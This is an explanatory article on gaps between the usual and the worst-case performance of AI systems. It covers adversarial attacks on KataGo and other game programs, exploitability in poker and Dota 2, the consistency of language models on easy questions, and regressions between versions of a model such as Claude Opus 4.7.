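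*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers greatly reduced the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44%, though the network remained vulnerable in some positions. The test used an existing attack, and KataGo's own repair had looked much better than ResTNet until someone trained a new adversary.

### Why stopping one attack doesn't stop the next

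Suppose *w*(*a*) is a program's win rate against attack *a*. Its worst-case performance is

min over all attacks *a* of *w*(*a*)

Training a Go program on a known attack raises its win rate against that attack. This is easy because the attack produces thousands of similar positions, and the network can learn from the game results which of its judgements were wrong. But the program's lowest win rate across all attacks doesn't rise as long as another attack works equally well, and an attacker who trains after the defender has finished can search for one. The defender therefore has to fix every weakness, including those nobody has found.

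This would matter less if KataGo could apply a lesson about one ring to the rest, as people do, but it seems to learn many separate lessons. The rings in these experiments differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, and in the shape of the group inside. To a human, they all call for the same response, which is to capture the inside group before the ring dies.

Wu therefore thinks it means little which variant an adversary finds. He regards nearly all of them, including the attack on the transformer, as examples of one weakness, and only the gift attack as distinct. Ring fights vary in about ten ways that he can easily describe, such as whether the ring has an eye, whether the inside group is alive, and whether a second ring lies inside the first. Even with only two possibilities for each, ten would give 1,024 combinations. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play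 produces plenty of them. Once an adversary finds one or two ring positions that KataGo misplays, it does not need to find more.

On this account KataGo has one big gap in its knowledge of Go, concerning rings, which developers have been filling in piece by piece, and at least one smaller gap. Training on a big enough collection of attacks might fill the ring gap completely. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, which in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The researchers suggest faster ways of searching for attacks, training methods that pit a program against a varied population of opponents, and defences that keep learning while an attacker is probing them. Human players already learn in something like this last way, because someone who loses a ring once will look out for the next one.

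### KataGo in 2026

No published test covers KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. The newest network attacked in this way dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a lot since then. In the May 2026 release notes for version 1.16.5, KataGo's developers described the program as still improving, and volunteers continue to donate computing for its training. By August 2026 it also supported transformer networks, which its developers consider generally much stronger for the same amount of computing. These networks are probably far better than the small transformer in the experiment, but no one knows whether they handle rings any better.

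The available evidence is informal. In *go lives* (2026), Lantz asked the American Go teacher Nate Morse whether the ring exploit still works. Morse replied that the most obvious versions are "sort of patched" and that anyone who tried them now would fail. He also said he fully believes that KataGo misjudges many other patterns, most of them harder for people to understand.

Both remarks fit the experiments. A player who copies a published ring attack is using a fixed attack, and KataGo has trained against those for years. The 2023 and 2024 networks also resisted the attacks published at the time, but researchers then beat them by training new adversaries. It is reasonable to expect an adversary trained against a 2026 network to succeed too, perhaps with more effort. Someone should test this prediction, because the newer networks have had two more years of training on ring positions.

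### The dispute over "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally had a title claiming that Go had been "unsolved". Its author changed the title after readers objected that Go had never been solved, which would require knowing perfect play. The argument about "superhuman" is harder to settle because both sides accept the experimental results.

People who still call KataGo superhuman point out how unusual the attack is. KataGo beats every human in normal games. To defeat it, researchers had to play a frozen copy millions of times and consult its network at every turn. No human champion has faced anything similar. One commenter imagined querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning trick, and doubted that using the trick would really count as beating Carlsen. Morse similarly argues that KataGo is a very strong Go player,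 that Shin Jin-seo (the world's top-ranked human) also makes mistakes, and that anyone who hunts hard enough for a player's mistakes will find some.

The reply is that KataGo makes a different kind of mistake. The post's author expected that a search would find weaknesses in Carlsen's play, but that only another top grandmaster could exploit them, whereas an adversary that loses to beginners can exploit KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues turn this distinction into a definition. They call a system *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions and deliberately and consistently get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, so the person doesn't have to see the trap coming but must find the right moves without hindsight.

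KataGo fails this test even when the substitute is an amateur. In the ring games, the amateur only has to capture the group inside the ring, which has few liberties and cannot escape. In the gift games, the amateur only has to avoid offering the gift. An amateur would do either almost every time. The words "on purpose" exclude lucky accidents, such as a beginner defusing the trap by wasting moves to capture stones that are already dead.

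Both sides are guessing about the comparison with Carlsen, since nobody can run that experiment. The human-robustness test doesn't depend on it. The test shows that KataGo plays some positions, reachable in a legal game, worse than a club player would, so "superhuman" accurately describes only its results in ordinary games.

### Shin Jin-seo's victory

In July 2026, a human player, Shin, beat KataGo two games to one in an official match in Seoul without using any exploit. Shin started every game with two extra stones on the board, an essential detail missing from PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

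White normally receives about 7 points, called komi, to make up for moving second. In this match KataGo, playing White, received only half a point, and Shin placed two stones before it could move. Morse puts Shin's combined advantage at 18 to 18.5 points. The time limits also favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during Shin's turns.

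Shin lost the first game. Morse recounts that KataGo's first move was so strange that Shin took it for an attempt to trick him, and that he played too cautiously and then too aggressively. 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* that he resigned after 245 moves. Two days later he won by 4.5 points in a game that lasted 290 moves and nearly five hours. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called it the first official win by any professional against KataGo. Shin won the deciding game on July 21 by 11.5 points.

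Shin planned to protect his lead. In the second game he chose the "flying dagger", a very complicated opening sequence that fills much of one corner. He had memorised the correct moves by studying with AI, so he could play through a large part of the board without giving KataGo chances to outplay him. After that he avoided fights where he could, and in the third game he deliberately gave up points to keep the position simple.

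Shin never triggered a blunder, though this could still be called exploiting KataGo, since the program doesn't account for the possibility that its opponent has memorised an opening. KataGo played the sequence well and kept gaining ground after it. If Shin began 18.5 points ahead, he gave back about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third, and won with what was left of his lead. Morse says the ring exploit was "not at all part" of the victory, and that using it would have been lame because anyone could do that.

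The result does not show that KataGo had got weaker, either, because it had never played Shin on these terms before and there is no earlier score to compare. It also does not show that people have caught up. The year after Lee Sedol's defeat, the Chinese champion Ke Jie also played AlphaGo without a handicap and lost 0–3. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, assumes that humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

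### How far ahead is KataGo?

If a program wins every even game, the score doesn't show how much better it is. A handicap match can measure that gap by finding the number of stones at which the games become close. This match suggests that for Shin, with these time limits, the number is around two, which is lower than many people had expected. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the general view beforehand was that a single win for Shin would count as a success.

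There was a basis for that view. FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games with a minute per move, and Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of them. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game against KataGo, his chance of winning at least two out of three would have been

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

So he probably did better against FineArt than a typical professional does, which is unsurprising for the world's best player with five hours to think. But three games are too few to tell how much better, since two wins out of three are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

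KataGo's settings add more uncertainty. The program has a handicap mode for playing weaker opponents. Its developers trained this mode by matching copies that searched a lot against copies that searched less, so the stronger side learned to set problems its opponent would probably get wrong. Morse says the organisers had turned such features down for the match, and he thinks KataGo might have won the second game with them. Without them, KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent were as good as itself. The same assumption explains why the standard estimate gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game, even though strong programs usually beat professionals from that position.

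The 20-second limit probably mattered less. Even a good home computer can run tens of thousands of visits in 20 seconds, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network surpasses the best humans with only 64 visits. But winning after giving the world's best player two stones is much harder than beating him on even terms. Some people who ran KataGo for longer at home during the second game also got different moves.

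The margins aren't a reliable forecast for an even game. A player who is 18 points ahead can give up a few points to avoid a dangerous fight, but a player who starts level would fall behind by doing so. Morse raises the idea that Shin, who lost only 7 points in the third game, could have kept an even game close, but says he doesn't believe it.

One match also can't show whether the gap is shrinking. Shin is stronger than the champions of 2016, partly because he learned from programs like KataGo, but the programs have improved too. Morse suspects that KataGo has little room left to improve, because he thinks a perfect player would gain less than one stone's worth of points (about 14) on it. If he is right, further human progress could eventually reduce the programs' lead even if the programs never got weaker. This is one teacher's estimate, and it applies to normal positions, not rings.

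Repeating the match under controlled conditions would help. The sponsors plan to hold it every year against that year's top-ranked player. Morse says that next time they may keep the two stones but turn on the handicap mode and let KataGo think during its opponent's turns.

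## Is the gap between usual and worst performance found outside Go?

Researchers have found gaps between usual and worst performance, like the one KataGo shows with rings, in simulated robots and poker programs, and human players found one in a program for the video game Dota 2. Other game programs have held up well against people trying to break them. Current language models still fail some questions that most people find easy. Comparing the games requires a measure of worst-case performance that also works when players hide information or bet money.

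### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Any other strategy may do worse against an opponent who knows it. Exploitability, introduced earlier for Go, measures how much worse in any such game:

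exploitability(σ) = max over all counter-strategies τ of *u*(τ, σ) − *v*

Here *u*(τ, σ) is what τ wins on average against σ, and *v* is what τ's side would get in equilibrium. The best response is the counter-strategy that wins the most. For Go, *v* was 50%.

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, and the value is 0. Suppose a player instead chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always makes the same choice earns, per round:

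- with rock, 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- with paper, 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- with scissors, 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

Mixing these choices only averages the three results, so always playing paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds, the player would lose about 100 points to an opponent who always plays paper.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium opponent, even though that strategy has the maximum exploitability of 1. Good results against a strong opponent therefore don't show that a strategy is hard to exploit. The best response to one strategy can also do very badly against others. Always choosing paper beats the player who always chooses rock, but loses every round to one who always chooses scissors. The Go adversary that beats KataGo but loses to novices is an extreme case.

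### Humanoid robots

Three years before the Go attack, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The robots had practised for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers stopped the runner's training and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

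The normal blocker wins 47% of games against this runner, while the adversary wins 86%. The adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner by always showing it a typical starting position. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games, but it beat the adversary in 99%. The adversary's wins had therefore depended on the runner seeing its position. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games against the normal runner, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to beat it.

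The attack did not always work. In a sumo game, where falling over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the adversary did worse than normal opponents. The adversary did much worse still when the wrestlers were four-legged robots with fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues suspect that a system becomes easier to attack as its opponent controls more of what the system observes.

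In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) found some evidence of a gap between usual and worst performance in a simple two-player game. Their attack failed until they let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. An ideal player would ignore the messages, but with 50 possible messages the adversary learned to beat its victim.

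Repairing the runner went much as it later did with KataGo. Training against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. When the researchers mixed in normal games, the runner forgot less, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. New adversaries then beat both repaired runners at least as often as the first had beaten the original, this time by lying in the way and tripping them. None of these robots was an expert by human standards, so the experiment doesn't show whether greater skill would have closed the gap.

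### Poker programs

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested some of the strongest poker programs of the time. The programs played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which a player can bet any number of chips. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to calculate a best response, so Lisý and Bowling built an approximation that they call local best response.

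It starts by treating all the private hands the program might hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the method looks up how often it would have acted that way with each hand and updates the probabilities. It then chooses its own action on the crude assumption that nobody will bet again. If *p* is its chance of having the better hand, a call is worth

*p* × (chips in the pot) − (1 − *p*) × (chips needed to call)

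With 10 chips in the pot, 5 to call and a 40% chance of winning, calling is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 chip. Folding is worth 0, so calling is better than folding. The method does a similar calculation for each bet size it considers. It makes only legal poker moves, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

Poker researchers count winnings in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. By that measure, fewer than 24 units separated the top three programs in their matches at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones against the local best response, which gives a lower bound on a program's worst-case loss. Each lost more than 3,180 units, which is more than four times the 750 a player loses by folding every hand.

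The competition results were also a poor guide to which program was least exploitable. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 and beat it head to head, but lost more to the local best response (3,763 units, compared with 3,302 for Act1). For this reason, *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a later poker program, also uses the local best response test.

Most of the losses came from grouping similar hands together and playing every hand in a group the same way, a shortcut the programs' designers had used to make the game small enough to solve. A program that kept all hands separate but planned for only a few bet sizes lost 2,403 units when the method used other sizes. However, unlike any human opponent, the method could look up what the program would do with every hand.

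The approximation depends on rules of thumb specific to poker. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes a more general method, training a program to beat the one being tested. The amount of training this takes measures how hard the tested program is to exploit. The attacks on KataGo use the same approach.

### OpenAI Five's public matches

On April 13, 2019, the program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Two days later, OpenAI (2019) invited the public to play it, partly to find out how exploitable it was. The company already knew that clever strategies could beat an earlier one-on-one version.

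*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program won 7,215 of 7,257 games over four days, or 99.4%. The human team abandoned the game in 3,140 of those wins. Excluding them lowers the win rate only to 99.0%.

Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 won at least once. One team won ten games in a row, which even a team with a 50% chance in each game would do only about once in a thousand attempts. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, its players avoided the large battles that the program relied on and attacked buildings in separate parts of the map. They also killed the small computer-controlled soldiers that the program needed to attack their base, and escaped by turning invisible, which the program couldn't handle.

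This was a repeatable way to win, but much harder to carry out than the ring exploit. Only a few other teams won even two games in a row, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and the players who beat the program had high ratings on average. Greg Brockman of OpenAI concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that hand-programmed bots have. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because players had only four days to look, whereas the ring exploit in Go went undiscovered for years.

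### Building programs that are harder to exploit

Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that keeps switching to the best reply to its latest opponent will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, never settling on the equilibrium mix. Some methods therefore try to approach an equilibrium directly. *Student of Games* (2021) tested one in a tiny version of poker and on a small map of the board game Scotland Yard, where exploitability can be estimated closely. Exploitability fell with more training and with more search, which ordinary self-play does not guarantee.

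Stratego is a much larger test, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Opponents can exploit a player's predictable habits, just as they can exploit someone who plays rock too often. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a program aiming for an approximate equilibrium reached the level of human experts. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues went further with Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). Their training rewards random variation in play and gradually reduces that reward. Reducing it too fast made the program's play less varied and often easy to exploit.

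Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. The researchers told him that the AI would not adapt to him, gave him time to prepare between games and paid him extra for each win. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes how two leading players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and conquest, also looked for weaknesses in a program. Each game had one human and six copies of the program, so an equal share of the score was 14.3%. The humans scored 22.5% against the program without search. They scored 5.7% when it searched for equilibrium play, though over only 35 games.

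These results are encouraging, but an expert looking for a weakness is a weaker test than a program trained to find one. Kellin Pelrine learned to beat KataGo only after a program had found a method he could copy. The results also don't prove that equilibrium methods are necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained with plain self-play for an online strategy game with hidden information. The program led all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

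Another approach is to train against many different opponents at once. Czempin and Gleave found that an adversary could beat a self-play program at a game of laser tag after less than 60% as much training as the program had received. When the program had trained against 80 opponents, an adversary needed almost twice as long to beat it. This defence used about 80 times as much computing, and adversaries that kept training still won on average. Delaying attacks may be enough, though, when the developer can limit how often outsiders play the program.

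### Easy questions for language models

General-purpose models can also do well on average and fail on particular inputs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, with small changes of wording, names or layout within each family. Models answered each question six times, without tools.

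The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%. This is a severe standard. If a model answers one question correctly five times out of six and never misses the other three, its chance of four correct answers in a row on the first question is

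C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 1/3

where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *n*. A single slip in 24 answers therefore reduces the family's score from 100% to 33%.

Small error rates compound, so some drop is inevitable. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only 61% of the time. The leading models did better because their errors cluster on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, failed about 2% of the questions almost every time and was hardly ever inconsistent on the rest. Kelly and colleagues argue that top models rarely lack the underlying capability, since they give at least one correct answer in nearly every family of questions. But one correct answer in 16, possibly to a different question in the family, is weak evidence that a model can answer the question it keeps getting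 wrong.

The researchers kept an opening question for a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar rule with seven models to the variants. The exam therefore overrepresents questions that models find hard, and its error rates are a poor guide to how often models fail at easy questions in general. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison were released after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target those 16 models' mistakes.

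The questions also had to be easy for people, so four people tried each opening question, and the researchers discarded its family if fewer than three succeeded. On the remaining questions, people were right only 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. The researchers did not test whether people answer consistently across repeated tries and variants. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models instead had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, and visual perception accounted for 73% of their wrong answers.

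The 86% is also not a worst-case score, because nobody searched for the inputs each of these models handles worst, the way the Go researchers did with KataGo. Such a search would probably find lower performance.

### Does scale close the gap?

Larger models are generally more consistent on the exam. GPT-6 Luna, one of the smallest, got whole families right 26% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-6 Astra. Scores have also risen quickly between versions, from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Fable 5.2. One exception to the size pattern is Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon, which scored above its flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, though the margins of error overlap.

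Extra reasoning time helps some models a great deal and others not at all:

| Model | Right on one try, high effort | Whole family right, low effort | Whole family right, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 65.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 35.3% | 67.6% |

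"High effort" here means the highest setting that Kelly and colleagues tested for each model. The gains from more reasoning depend on the kind of question. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks with more reasoning, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. This is probably because reasoning can catch a calculation error but is little help if the model has misread the picture. Extra search likewise did not protect KataGo from the ring attack.

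The evidence that scale helps is weaker for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues in which two aspects of reliability, consistency between runs and robustness to small changes, improved more slowly than average accuracy.

Switching to another company's model may not help either, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. The models failed that variant 78 times and the other three questions in the family 11 times in total.

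## Do new versions of a model lose abilities the old ones had?

A new version of a model usually scores higher overall than the old one, but it almost always gets some questions wrong that the old one got right. Most of these losses are scattered across individual questions, but occasionally a whole skill gets worse. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of finding passages in long documents. Such a drop is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether the model has lost the ability.

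### Two ways to count negative flips

Besides negative flips, which go from right to wrong, an update produces positive flips, which go from wrong to right. All other items stay right or stay wrong, so if each quantity is a share of the whole test,

new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flips − negative flips

Researchers define "negative flip rate" in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of negative flips by the number of items in the test, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of items the old model got right.

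Suppose an old model answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly and a new one answers 76. If the new model misses 8 questions that the old one got right, it must have correctly answered 14 that the old one missed.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Old model wrong | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The first rate is 8/100 = 8%, and the second is 8/70 = 11.4%. The second is more useful to a customer who relies on the old model, because it estimates how much of what works today will stop working. But it can look alarming when the old model was weak. If the old model had answered only 10 questions correctly and the new model got 5 of those wrong, the first rate would be 5% and the second 50%.

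If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the new model would be expected to fail on 24% of the 70 questions the old one got right, which is 16.8 flips. Yan and colleagues divide the actual number of flips by this expected number to get a relative rate, here 8/16.8 = 48%. The two models therefore agree a good deal more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated.

### Retraining alone produces flips

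Yan and colleagues compared two photo-labeling networks that had the same design and training images and differed only in their random starting weights. Both labeled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2% of the test images, with no gain in accuracy.

ResNet-152 has a better design than AlexNet, an early network, and is much more accurate, but it still misclassified some images that AlexNet had classified correctly. These negative flips occurred on 3% of all images.

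These results show that an isolated negative flip is weak evidence that a new model lacks an ability, even though a customer whose photo is now mislabeled has lost something. The second of the two identical networks had not forgotten anything, because it never had the first one's weights, and it was no worse at recognizing images. Each network happened to get a different set of borderline images right.

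### Six updates of open language models

Sheng and Lu looked for flips in real releases of language models by comparing six pairs of old and new versions from four open-weight families. They used six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose in all six pairs, but each pair also had negative flips. The table shows the five pairs in the main comparison on four of the benchmarks. The flip rates are shares of the items the old model got right.

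| Update | Average accuracy gain | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | School math (GSM8K) | Competition math (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 4 points | 29.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6 points | 29.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 7 points | 28.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 9 points | 27.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
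| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 20 points | 24.7% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% |

The sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, gained 29 points. Sheng and Lu treat it separately because the new model was so much stronger.

The new version of Mistral failed 248 of the 449 competition problems that the old one had solved. That is 55.2%, the highest rate in the table, but only about 5% of the 5,000 problems in the set. Accuracy still rose by 1.8 points because the new version solved a larger number of problems that the old one had failed. Neither version was good at this kind of mathematics, so many of the old version's successes were probably borderline.

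Luck also inflates flip rates on multiple-choice tests. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has four options per question, and the models scored not far above the 25% that guessing would give. A new model that guesses will miss, on average, three out of four questions that an old model guessed correctly. Flip rates on GPQA ran from 29% to 47%, and much of this is probably due to lucky guesses that the new model didn't repeat. Flips were rare on school mathematics when the new version got nearly everything right, because it made few errors of any kind.

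Sheng and Lu took one answer per question and had each model always choose its most probable next word, so the results are reproducible, and the random variation that Liu and Han found between runs of coding agents doesn't explain them. But one answer doesn't show whether the new model would succeed on a slightly reworded question. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and did not use a reasoning mode. Larger models that reason before answering probably have lower flip rates on these tests, because they make fewer mistakes on them.

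### Predicting and preventing flips

A customer could avoid some of the damage by spotting likely flips and sending those questions to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signals that don't require knowing the right answer. The simplest is the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Another, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable an answer is under the new model than under the old one.

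The researchers scored each signal by how often it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen item that didn't flip. A useless signal would score 50%. On the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's low confidence scored 82% to 85%. In practice, nobody knows which questions those are. Across all questions, the score dropped to between 59% and 63%, probably because the new model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong.

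The best signal varied by task. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. Likelihood drift and related measures were more often useful for programming and hard mathematics, where a model can write a fluent answer that contains a fatal error. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best single one.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three cases. They used signals that compare the two versions:

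| Update and test | Share of flips repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school math | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, programming problems (HumanEval) | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Choosing questions at random would have repaired about 10% of the flips, so the signals did carry information. Accuracy hardly improved because the old model also failed some questions that the new one would have answered correctly. The one clear gain equals about three problems on a 164-problem test, and Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results. The method also requires running both models and having access to their internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

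Developers can instead try to prevent flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty for one image = (α + β · *c*) × distance between the two networks' outputs

Here *c* is 1 if the old network labeled the image correctly and 0 if it didn't, and α and β are constants. The penalty keeps the new network close to the old one, mainly on images the old one got right. Retraining the same small network with this penalty cut flips from 6.44% of all images to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Simply giving more weight to the images that the old network got right worked badly, raising flips from 7.8% to 11.1% on a second set of photographs.

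*MUSCLE*, a 2024 paper by Echterhoff and colleagues, extended the idea from image models to large language models. It trained an adapter, a small added component that makes a new version more compatible with the old one. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, credit *MUSCLE* with showing that updates can break individual cases even when average performance improves. These methods reduce flips but don't eliminate them, and a developer has to decide that consistency is worth the effort.

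### Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7

A drop across a whole type of task is stronger evidence of a loss than scattered flips. The Opus 4.7 results include an unusually large drop of this kind. They appear in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's report on the model. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, an English commentary by the blogger thezvi, also gives the main figures.

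The test, called MRCR, gives a model a very long conversation that contains several similar pieces of writing. The model must return the one at a given position, such as the fourth poem about a certain subject, which requires telling it apart from near-copies. Anthropic used the hardest setting, with eight such passages. Length is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text typically a little shorter than a word. The 256,000-token group contains prompts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the million-token group covers roughly 524,000 to 1,024,000.

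The table compares these results with scores on a coding test and a second long-document test, GraphWalks. The Opus 4.8 scores and all the GraphWalks scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which the company released in May.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4 | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| MRCR, 256,000 tokens | 91.9 | 59.2 | – |
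| MRCR, 1 million tokens | 78.3 | 32.2 | – |
| GraphWalks, search, 256,000 tokens | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| GraphWalks, search, 1 million tokens | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, parents, 256,000 tokens | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| GraphWalks, parents, 1 million tokens | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

Opus 4.7 also improved on other coding tests, rising from 80.8% to 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 65.4% to 69.4% on a test of command-line work. But its MRCR score fell by 32.7 points at the shorter length and 46.1 points at the longer one. Anthropic had listed long-context reasoning among the older model's strengths.

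Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on three of the four versions of GraphWalks, so it had not become worse at long documents in general. GraphWalks fills the model's input with a network of points labeled with meaningless codes. In the search task, the model must list every point a given number of steps from a starting point, and in the parents task, it must find the points that link directly to a given one. Both tasks require the model to combine information from across a huge input. The loss seems confined to something MRCR requires and GraphWalks doesn't, perhaps telling near-identical passages apart and keeping track of their order.

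### Did Opus 4.7 lose the ability or the time to think?

Anthropic's report doesn't explain the drop. The blogger thezvi's understanding is that it came from the loss of fixed thinking budgets, which let the customer set an amount of written reasoning before the model answers. Opus 4.6 could use a very large fixed budget. Opus 4.7 instead uses adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason and the customer can only adjust a general effort setting.

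The test conditions are consistent with this explanation. Opus 4.6 had a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens, and Opus 4.7 ran at maximum effort. If Opus 4.7 classed the poem lookup as easy, it may have stopped reasoning long before 64,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 could have used the extra reasoning to list all eight passages and count them.

However, maximum effort allows a model to reason at length, and Opus 4.7 did well on GraphWalks. Its new tokenizer may also have contributed. According to Anthropic's announcement, the same document can come to up to 35% more tokens in Opus 4.7, which may make a passage harder to find because the model has more tokens to search.

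The published comparison has only one thinking setting for each version, so it can't show whether the setting or the model caused the drop in score. Opus 4.6 can also use adaptive thinking, so running it on MRCR at maximum effort without the fixed budget would largely answer the question. A score of around 60% would mean that the setting explains the drop, and a score near 92% would mean that the model itself changed.

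The cause makes little difference to customers, because they can't give Opus 4.7 the old budget. The change has lasted. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that thinking is always on in that model and that requesting a fixed budget returns an error. If thezvi is right, the newer models may still have the ability, but customers can't directly reproduce the conditions in which Opus 4.6 showed it.

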